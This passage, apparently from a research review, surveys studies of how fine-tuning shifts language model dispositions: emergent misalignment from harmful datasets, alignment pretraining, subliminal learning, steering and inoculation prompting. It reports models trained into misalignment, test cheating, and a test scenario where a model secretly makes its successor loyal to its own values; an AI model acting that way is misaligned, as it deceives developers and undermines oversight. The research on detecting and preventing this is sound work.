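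The evidence conflicts on whether emergent misalignment is more severe in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity, with emergent misalignment appearing consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and found no clear relationship with size. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model averaged 0.565, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 0.306, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 0.001. Qwen's score may be so low because LoRA could not reach many of the components that carry information between its tokens. All eight models were well below 200 billion parameters, so these results do not rule out a strong effect of size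 among larger models.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models mastered the coding task before they became broadly misaligned. This delay is compatible with the persona selection model. In Model C, every example raises the malicious character's log-odds by the same amount, but the character starts out so improbable that the first few examples change behaviour very little.

### A common path is not a common endpoint

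If a character affects behaviour everywhere, what a model learns in one domain should be regularly related to how it behaves in another. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for this relationship in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. They trained the models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same trait in others. They also varied settings such as the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training.

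The relationship was roughly a straight line after they converted the rates to probits. A probit is the point on a standard normal curve below which a given share of the distribution lies. Like log-odds, probits stretch out the rates near 0 and 1. The line is

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate of the trait in the training domain, p_out is the rate in another domain and Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to probits. In all 14 pairs of domains in their main comparison, a single line for the five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation.

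A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. For sycophancy, the predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth model. For unsafe answers, the median was 67%, and in 7 of 50 tests the predictions were worse than guessing that model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. OLMo was a clear exception in one case, with a slope of 0.16 for medical questions after training on dangerous sports advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

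The slope β compares two domains after training, whereas the retention slope compares two models before and after training. Models can fall on a common line with slope β whether training shifts them by a fixed amount or pulls them toward a target. A model on this line is at the point (u, α + βu), where u is its probit in the training domain. If training adds d to u and βd to the other probit, the model moves to (u + d, α + β(u + d)), which is on the same line. If training instead closes a fraction k of the distance to a target at (T, α + βT), the first coordinate becomes (1 − k)u + kT, and the model also stays on the line.

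The line shows that models follow a common path, but in these experiments they stopped at different places along it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Rates in the training domain were as high as 98% in some runs and far lower in others.

The choice of which layers to train did change the line for unsafe answers. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers, the slope was generally lower for deeper layers. With training on medical advice and testing on home repairs, it was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. They also compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers in the training domain. Where those rates were at least 50%, training the last layers led to a median of 28 percentage points fewer unsafe answers in other domains. At low rates, there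 was little difference.

This result is hard to explain if the probability of one unsafe character governs all behaviour, because models with equal rates in the training domain would then have equal rates in other domains. Later layers may be able to learn unsafe medical answers with less effect on the model's general character. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and rates in other domains were about as high as in the training domain.

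Unsafe advice is also a much broader category than the malice in the original experiments. A judge for unsafe advice flagged 25.4% of answers about medicine and home repairs, while the usual scoring for emergent misalignment flagged 4.3% of the same answers. The line may therefore describe the spread of bad advice better than it describes a change to a malicious character.

### Different data, different characters

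In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) examined whether misaligned models describe themselves in a way that matches their behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The table also gives the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

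| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models also differed in how often they identified their own harmful answers. When shown one beside an alternative, the model trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful answers only 14% of the time, although it picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

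*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) appears to disagree. It found that models rated themselves as more harmful after training on harmful code or false trivia, and as less harmful after further training corrected their behaviour. But the measures differ, and on a scale from 0 to 1, even the models that always chose the aligned description rated themselves as more misaligned (0.28 to 0.41) than the original model did (0.04). Training had changed how they described themselves, but not enough to change which of two descriptions they chose.

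The persona selection model can accommodate both groups, because fiction and history contain many people who do harm while insisting on their good intentions. But the two groups correspond to different characters. If each dataset favours a different character, each has a different target, and the models would not all converge on one form of misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues found similar variety across eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the usual eight questions. In the median pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was 0.28 on their scale, four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce. The few models with the highest overall rates had much more similar profiles. That could indicate convergence, but models near the top of a scale also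 have less room to differ.

Misalignment also varies with the prompt. Li and colleagues measured how far the original model's activations on 822 prompts were from its average activations on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated because they reported the layer where it was strongest. For the advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Even so, the result agrees with the linear approximation described earlier.

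Li and colleagues then compared the insecure-code models with ordinary models prompted to be evil. For the prompted models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely, from −0.66 in OLMo to 0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the evil prompt and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation, so the argument does not apply equally to all four models.

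### Damage to the characters themselves

Harmful training may also affect a model's ability to represent characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, distinguish this from a change in which character the model favours. They hypothesise that the model's representations of different characters deteriorate, so it plays each one more crudely and less consistently.

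Researchers asked versions of four large models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Consistency, measured by asking each question ten times, fell by an average of 75% in the versions of the four models trained on insecure code and 60% in those trained on secure code. So most of the drop came from fine-tuning in general, and the rest from the harmful content. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge did not fall detectably, so a broad loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

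Costa and Vicente also gave one of the models, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions in its activations carried the differences between them. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, PR is n, and if it all lies along one direction, PR is 1. Moving every character the same distance in the same direction leaves PR unchanged. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that reduction went beyond the effect of secure code. Averaged over all layers, however, the extra reduction was only 0.5 points. The damage, if that is the right word, was mostly near the output.

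The insecure-code models' moral values also didn't match those of a villain. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, but most of the insecure-code models, without any role-play, rated these values highly, along with nearly everything else on the questionnaire.

The spread between the 100 characters' average answers grew by 37% to 112% in the four models, whereas attraction toward one malicious character should have made the answers more alike. Part of this increase comes from the general move toward the ends of the scale. But the increase resembles the widening of persona effects that Zhou and colleagues found after ordinary training. It suggests that harmful training can pull a model's default behaviour toward a target while pushing its other characters further apart.

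## The same training applied to different starting models

When researchers give identical training to models with different dispositions, the differences usually shrink but don't disappear. In the experiment closest to a direct test, about half of the initial difference in misalignment remained after SFT and DPO. But two models in that experiment started with the same rate of misalignment on one set of questions and ended with very different rates, so the outcome depends on more than the starting rate.

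### Two models crossed with two datasets

Language models show many of the cognitive biases psychologists have found in people. For example, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether such biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three random seeds, which produced 12 fine-tuned models. They call this design cross-tuning. Tulu-2, normally used with OLMo, consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, normally used with T5, covers over a thousand kinds of language task.

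The study measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for instance, the second prompt mentioned an irrelevant figure of 74% before asking what percentage of a budget to allocate. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive scores mean a bias in the usual human direction.

Each model's 32 scores define a point in 32-dimensional space. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the points by pretrained model and then by dataset, and compared how well each grouping separated them. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is near 1 for tight groups that are far apart and near 0 for overlapping ones.

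| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by pretraining clearly works better than grouping them by dataset, and by this measure it is as good as the grouping an algorithm found without labels. If fine-tuning had pulled both models all the way to a target set by the dataset, the fine-tuned models would have grouped by dataset. Still, a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different pretraining were only 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining. Randomness in training explains some of the remaining spread. For example, OLMo's scores for negativity bias after training on Tulu-2 were −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 with the three seeds.

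The averages over seeds show that the balance differs from bias to bias.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

For the framing effect, the dataset hardly mattered. For the illusion of control, both models scored 0.13 higher with Flan than with Tulu-2, as we would expect if fine-tuning shifted them by a fixed amount, but scores varied about as much between seeds. For information bias, a preference for information that can't affect the decision, T5 scored much higher with Flan than with Tulu-2, but OLMo did not.

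A retention slope also requires the scores before fine-tuning, which the paper gives for only a few biases. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo started at 0.04 and T5 at −0.03, and neither score differed significantly from zero. T5 scored 0.28 higher than OLMo after both were trained on Tulu-2, and 0.33 higher after Flan. The pretrained models therefore differed in some way that this test barely detected until after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues call such a hidden tendency a latent bias. Displacement and attraction both predict the final disposition from the measured starting disposition, so neither allows for a latent bias. Because a bias can be latent, grouping by pretrained model shows that the starting model matters but doesn't show that its initial measured biases survived.

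The two models also have different architectures, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining could come from architecture. Itzhak and colleagues also examined six public models built on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose architectures are much more similar. Other developers had fully fine-tuned these models on Tulu-2 or a dataset called ShareGPT. The six models also grouped by pretraining, which reduces the concern about architecture.

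The small amount of training is a more serious problem. To save computing time, the main experiment used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The published Flan-T5, which had full fine-tuning, scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.90 for favouring its own group. The reduced version averaged 0.10 and 0.19 on the same measures. If training gradually pulls models toward a target, stopping early leaves more of their initial differences, so this experiment may understate the influence of the fine-tuning data.

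### Four models with different rates of misalignment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems misbehaved in the documents added for one model and behaved well in those added for the other.

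The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. Most questions came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The researchers averaged the results over eight prompt formats, half of which reversed the order of the options.

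All four models then received the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. Both stages included safety examples. The table gives the share of misaligned choices under a prompt that identifies the model as an AI, the condition most similar between the tests before and after post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions, before and after | Textbook questions, before and after |
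|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% → 41.0% | 39.6% → 38.8% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% → 31.4% | 21.7% → 25.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% → 26.8% | 40.1% → 19.1% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% → 12.4% | 5.9% → 9.6% |

Tice and colleagues don't calculate a retention slope, but these rates are enough to estimate one. The slope of the best-fitting line through the four models is

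b = Σ(x − x̄)(x' − x̄') / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x and x' are a model's dispositions before and after post-training, and x̄ and x̄' are the averages over the four models. On the article questions, b is 0.48 in percentages and 0.55 in log-odds. On the textbook questions, it is 0.52 and 0.54. Post-training therefore removed about half of the initial differences, and the choice of scale makes little difference here.

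Nor does the estimate depend on the exact system prompt. When the researchers instead told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the log-odds of a misaligned choice on the article questions fell by 0.18 to 0.33 in all four models. The slope in log-odds stayed at 0.55. (This prompt itself acts roughly like a displacement.)

Measurement noise probably didn't flatten the slope much, because the standard errors across prompt formats were at most about 2 percentage points, while the starting rates differed by over 40. But these errors don't include chance differences between pretraining runs, and the researchers ran only one per condition because each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours. With only four points, the slope also depends heavily on each one. Without the model trained on text about misaligned AI, the slope on the article questions rises from 0.55 to 0.77.

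### Why the best model got worse

Post-training made the most aligned model slightly worse, from 9.2% to 12.4%, and the unfiltered model slightly better. This is consistent with a pull toward a target between the two starting rates, but not with a constant shift.

Seven further models make this pattern clearer. Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents to some of them only in the last 9% of base-model training, or in a short extra stage at the end, and trained others on a combination of aligned documents and filtered text. Before post-training, the six models trained on documents about aligned AI chose misaligned options on the article questions between 0.9% and 9.2% of the time. All six chose them more often afterward. The four models that started above 44% all chose them less often, and the filtered model, which started at 31%, hardly changed. A line through all 11 models, comparing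 log-odds before and after post-training, has a slope of 0.33. It crosses the line of no change at a rate of 29%, which would be the target if post-training pulls models toward one.

A target of 29% is strange for training that included safety examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that the training didn't match the test. The safety examples mostly taught models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. If they are right, 29% is the rate this mixture of data happens to produce on questions it doesn't cover, not a rate anyone trained for.

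How much of a difference remained after fine-tuning also depended on when the model had acquired it. The table compares the unfiltered model with the three models trained on both the aligned documents and unfiltered text.

| When the aligned documents appeared | Rate before | Rate after | Share of log-odds gap to unfiltered model retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 12.4% | 77% |
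| Last 9% of base-model training | 6.0% | 20.2% | 40% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 32% |

Late documents had the largest effect on the base model, but post-training then removed more of that effect than it did in the other models. Under the attraction equation, all three models should have retained the same share of the effect, because they went through the same post-training. The models trained on the documents throughout pretraining were also trained on ten times as many of them, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

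### Equal starting rates with unequal results

The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining started slightly worse than the unfiltered model on the article questions and finished 14 points better. The retention slope for these two models alone is about −2.6.

On the textbook questions, the two models started at 40.1% and 39.6%, a difference well within the error of the test, and finished at 19.1% and 38.8%. If the final disposition depended only on the starting disposition, the same training would have left them at about the same rate. For this pair, the result rules out displacement, attraction, and every other rule that predicts the final rate from the starting rate alone.

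Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have reported for toxic text. Under the linear approximation, this could happen because a model that has learned to represent misaligned AI clearly might have a stronger kernel between the safety examples and the test questions, so each training step would move its answers further. A model can contain information about the result of fine-tuning that doesn't show in its answers. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation.

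The other two models trained on documents about misaligned AI do not fit this explanation well. Those trained on the documents only late in training finished at 47% and 48% on the article questions, above the unfiltered model's 41%. The model trained on them throughout had also behaved oddly before post-training. Its misalignment fell sharply early in the last stage of base-model training, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers found no obvious error in their set-up. Each condition was run only once, so an accident in this model's run remains possible.

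The two-option format could also distort the comparison. If a model chooses by position on a share s of questions, and would choose the misaligned option at rate r on the rest, reversing the options on half of the prompts gives a measured rate of

0.5s + (1 − s)r.

Position bias therefore pushes every model toward 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias in the study, which may have hidden some of its improvement. But position would have to decide about 60% of the model's answers to explain its whole 14-point disadvantage, and Tice and colleagues describe the bias in their models as small.

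The questions are also simple, with one turn and no tools. Other dispositions may be less durable. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a personality test covering narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The finding that half of the difference survives therefore applies only to these questions and this post-training.

### Whether one multiplier describes the change

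Instead of comparing models, one can compare how a single model answers as different people. As an earlier section explained, Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute of a persona and measured the movement in log-odds before and after training. They also tested how well a simple rule predicts the second movement, y, from the first, x:

y = gx.

The multiplier g plays the same role as the retention slope, so it is 1 if training adds the same amount to the log-odds for every persona.

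The researchers compared this single-multiplier rule with one that had a separate multiplier for each combination of 57 attributes and three kinds of task. They fitted both rules to 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones in seven pairs of open models. Between the base model and the first trained version, the single multiplier accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the persona effects. Separate multipliers improved predictions in six of the seven pairs, but by at most 3.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

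The single multiplier described DPO much better than SFT. Zhou and colleagues had separate SFT and DPO versions of three models, and they compared the multiplier's error with the error from assuming that nothing had changed. The multiplier left 63% to 97% of that error for SFT, but only 22% to 31% for DPO. DPO thus seems to rescale persona effects by a common factor, while SFT changes different attributes by different factors. The contrast remained in OLMo-3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts, so it doesn't seem to arise only because small changes may be easier to describe with one number.

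A common factor other than 1 suggests a third simple possibility, that training multiplies the log-odds. Any training that makes a model more confident in all its answers would do this. If it multiplied every log-odds by 1.5, two models at 40% and 60% would move to 35% and 65%, and the retention slope would be 1.5.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting one model's changes with multipliers fitted to another. When they adjusted only the overall strength, the borrowed multipliers did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 tests. Borrowing between Tülu and Llama-3.1, which share a base model but were trained differently, gave no significant advantage in either direction. All these results come from forced choices between two letters in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they may not extend to ordinary conversation.

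### Learning a trait from unrelated data

In subliminal learning, whether training has any effect can depend on the starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. In these experiments, a teacher model that preferred some animal generated data, often nothing but numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to the animal. A student model fine-tuned on the filtered data came to prefer the same animal when it shared a starting model with the teacher, but not when their initial weights were unrelated.

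A theorem from the same work explains why a shared start helps. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of gradients of the model's outputs on some input. The student still has the original weights, so the teacher's outputs on that input differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

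Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of the two changes is

Δ·Δ_S = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it unless the change left the teacher's outputs on that input exactly as they were. This is true for any input, however irrelevant to the trait. If Δ came from one gradient step on some loss, the student's own loss on that task also falls or stays the same, even though the student never saw the task.

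*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many training steps and tests it on a small image classifier with two sets of outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with the first set. The student learned only to copy the teacher's second set, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It still became much better than chance at recognising digits, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher. When the starting weights differ, the teacher and student have different gradients, so JᵀJ becomes a product of two unrelated matrices and there is no guarantee about the direction in which the student moves.

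### Why the two pictures coincide

Each step in this derivation is proportional to the distance between teacher and student, so the student's training is a form of attraction with the teacher as its target. But the student starts where the teacher started. If θ₀ is their shared starting point, moving a fraction k of the way to the teacher gives

θ₀ + k(θ_T − θ₀) = θ₀ + kΔ,

which is also what one gets by adding a fixed share of the teacher's task vector. The usual experiment can't distinguish attraction to the teacher from displacement by kΔ.

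The two accounts predict different results if the student starts at θ₀ + δ instead of θ₀. Its first step is ηJᵀJ(Δ − δ), and its difference from an unmodified student shrinks from δ to (I − ηJᵀJ)δ. Training reduces the parts of δ that affect outputs on the training data and leaves the rest unchanged. One could test this by giving the student a preference for owls and training it on numbers from the original model. If the student moves toward its teacher, the preference should fade, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. If the data add a fixed shift, the preference should change only by as much as the same numbers change it in an unmodified student.

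Some results suggest that the student doesn't move toward the teacher's disposition in every respect. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to love or hate an animal or colour. Students of cat-loving teachers named cats as the animal they loved 42% of the time, and students of cat-hating teachers did so 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. These students seem to have learned that cats were important to the teacher, but not whether the teacher loved or hated them. But students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

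A student's traits can also move away from the teacher's. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that some students became less fond of the teacher's favourite animal, often when the original model already liked it. This is hard to explain as a pull toward the teacher, whose preference should be stronger. In the same experiments, a KL penalty for diverging from the original model prevented most of the transfer. It cut the average increase in preference in the number experiments from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. The penalty worked better early in training than late. If training pulled the student toward a target, the most recent influence should matter most. However, the researchers averaged the preference over all of training, and an early penalty has more time to lower that average.

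### How much a shared start matters

Tang and colleagues used small models whose initial weights and pretraining data order they could vary separately. They compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students trained on numbers from unmodified models. The table gives the results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students, in points |
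|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer is far stronger when the models share a starting point, but some occurs even when they don't. The last column includes only students that beat every control, so the typical increase between unrelated models is smaller than the column shows. The strongest transfer between different models often came after such long training that the students also got worse at predicting text.

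Other evidence on unrelated models is mixed. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters when its teacher had the same base model. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. But *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students with a different base model acquired the trait at least as well as students with the same one in all eight settings tested. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found transfer across base models, but it was weak.

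These results may involve different kinds of signal. *Channel Location* attributes its result to relationships between tokens in the output layer. These become similar in any two models trained on similar text, so a signal that relies on them doesn't need shared weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likens the teacher to a random network, which links preferences to numbers in arbitrary ways that only a near-copy can decode. Tang and colleagues found evidence of a simple statistical signal. They replaced the numbers in the training data with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

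The form of training also matters. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting model when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from sampled numbers. These probabilities include those for animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. Training on them is much closer to ordinary SFT, where the data specify the target directly and any starting model can move toward it.

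Tang and colleagues also tested how the same data affect one model at different stages of its pretraining. They made a teacher and a student from each of 13 versions of each model, then trained every student on every teacher's numbers. The amount of transfer was roughly the product of one value for the teacher and one for the student, with a small correction for how near the two versions were in pretraining. This formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia models. Some versions were good teachers but poor students. The same data moved some students much further than others, mainly because some versions learned from it more readily.

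## Shifting a model during training and then removing the shift

Researchers can push a model toward a trait during training, then remove the push before testing. If fine-tuning shifts dispositions by a fixed amount (displacement), the push should not change the final result, but if it pulls them toward a target (attraction), the model should end up with less of the trait than it would have without the push. Experiments with steering vectors and prompts mostly fit attraction. But a prompt can also reduce the trait on ordinary tests by tying it to the training context.

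Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 for some bad trait (a rate of 1.8%), and harmful data pull it toward T = 0 (50%) with k = 0.75. Adding a push of s during training and removing it afterward leaves the model's log-odds ks lower than ordinary training would. The table compares this with a fixed displacement of d = 3, which gives the same result when there is no push.

| Push during training, in log-odds | Final rate under attraction | Final rate under displacement |
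|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from the trait) | 62% | 27% |
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 27% |

A push of 4 takes the model exactly to the target, so training changes nothing. A stronger push makes training reduce the trait, so the model ends up better than it started. A push away from the trait makes the model worse.

The result should also depend on the training objective. SFT changes a model only where its outputs differ from the data, so a shift can reduce what the model learns. DPO depends on how far the model has moved from its reference model, so a shift applied to both models cancels out. The model should therefore learn as much from DPO with the shift as without it. The main experiments so far have used SFT.

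### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues tried this with persona vectors, the activation directions they had found for character traits. They trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. One dataset contained only wrong answers to maths problems. During training, they added the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations, a method they call preventative steering. After they removed the vector, the models stayed much closer to their original behaviour than models trained without it. Their explanation is that the vector already produces the change needed to fit the data, so training doesn't have to produce it by changing the weights.

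They compared preventative steering with training normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model runs. Subtraction also suppressed the traits, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preventative steering had little or no effect on those scores.

Steering during training also doesn't seem to work just by stopping the model from learning. A steering strength of 3 was enough to prevent all evil behaviour after training on flawed medical answers. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues used the same strength while training on correct medical answers. The model's rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, as it did without steering. Its MMLU score was 72.3, compared with 72.4 before training and 68.8 after training without steering.

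If the vector has the same effect before and after training, a constant shift can't explain why steering prevented the traits. But ordinary assistants show almost no evil, so a test of evil behaviour can't show whether strong steering leaves a model less evil than it was before training, as in the last row of the table.

### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can also shift the model during training, in place of a vector. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish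 but not in capitals.

Tan and colleagues tested the same method on emergent misalignment, using three datasets: insecure code, solutions that cheat on tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed, as did a meaningless string.

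Attraction can explain why the models kept the narrow behaviour, since the prompt made them more malicious but they still had to learn to write insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt used a prompt that requested the insecure code itself, as a legitimate security exercise. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and the insecure share of the model's code also fell, from about 28% to 10%.

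In another experiment, Tan and colleagues created the shift themselves by first teaching a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalised. Including "You are Bob" in this training reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A prompt with no original connection to Spanish could therefore reduce the learning of Spanish once the model associated the two.

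### Whether a stronger push prevents more

If training closes a gap, prompts that elicit more of a trait before training should prevent more of it when used during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, looking at cheating on coding tasks, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Prompts that elicited the bad behaviour more strongly tended to prevent it better when used in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

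They also proposed an equation for the effect. Let x and x' be the level of a trait under the ordinary prompt before and after training, x_s its level under the inoculation prompt before training, and T its level in the training data. If training brings the model all the way to T under the inoculation prompt, then

x' − x = h(T − x_s),

where h is the share of the change that carries over to the ordinary prompt. When h is 1, this is complete attraction with a push of x_s − x. Under displacement, the change would be the same whatever the value of x_s.

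To test the equation, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, or both empathetic and playful, while the prompt requested only one of the two traits. They scored eight traits from 0 to 100. Across 32 comparisons, h was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. The more a prompt had raised a trait before training, the less of that trait the model learned. In one case, the prompt raised a trait above its level in the data, and training left the model with less of that trait than it had originally, which is the overshoot that attraction predicts. Requesting playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

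Other results fit the equation less well. None of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. With two of the four, it solved more problems correctly after training than before, although every training solution was a cheat. Three prompts elicited a lot of sycophancy but did little to prevent it. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in a prompt that asked the model to treat the user's solution as correct made the prompt much less effective.

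*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts often failed to elicit emergent misalignment from the untrained model, possibly because it refused harmful requests. The behaviour a prompt elicits is therefore an unreliable measure of how strongly it pushes the model during training. That push may also change as training continues. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation could become less effective with more training, and they suspect that training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt.

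### Requests for bad behaviour on harmless data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, found that inoculation prompting did not protect against changes in personality. They trained models on harmless tasks, such as maths and legal reasoning, and tested them for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, these traits increased clearly with both inoculation prompting and plain SFT, but did not increase significantly with a KL penalty.

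This is only weak evidence against attraction. The prompts requested faults such as cheating or bad logic, not narcissism, and only some of the training examples included a request. The responses were ordinary answers to the tasks, so the data contained no bad behaviour for a prompt to explain. If the requests pushed the model toward the dark traits, attraction to harmless data should have reduced those traits, which didn't happen. But if the requests had little effect on those traits, inoculation should give much the same result as plain SFT.

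### A trait tied to the training prompt

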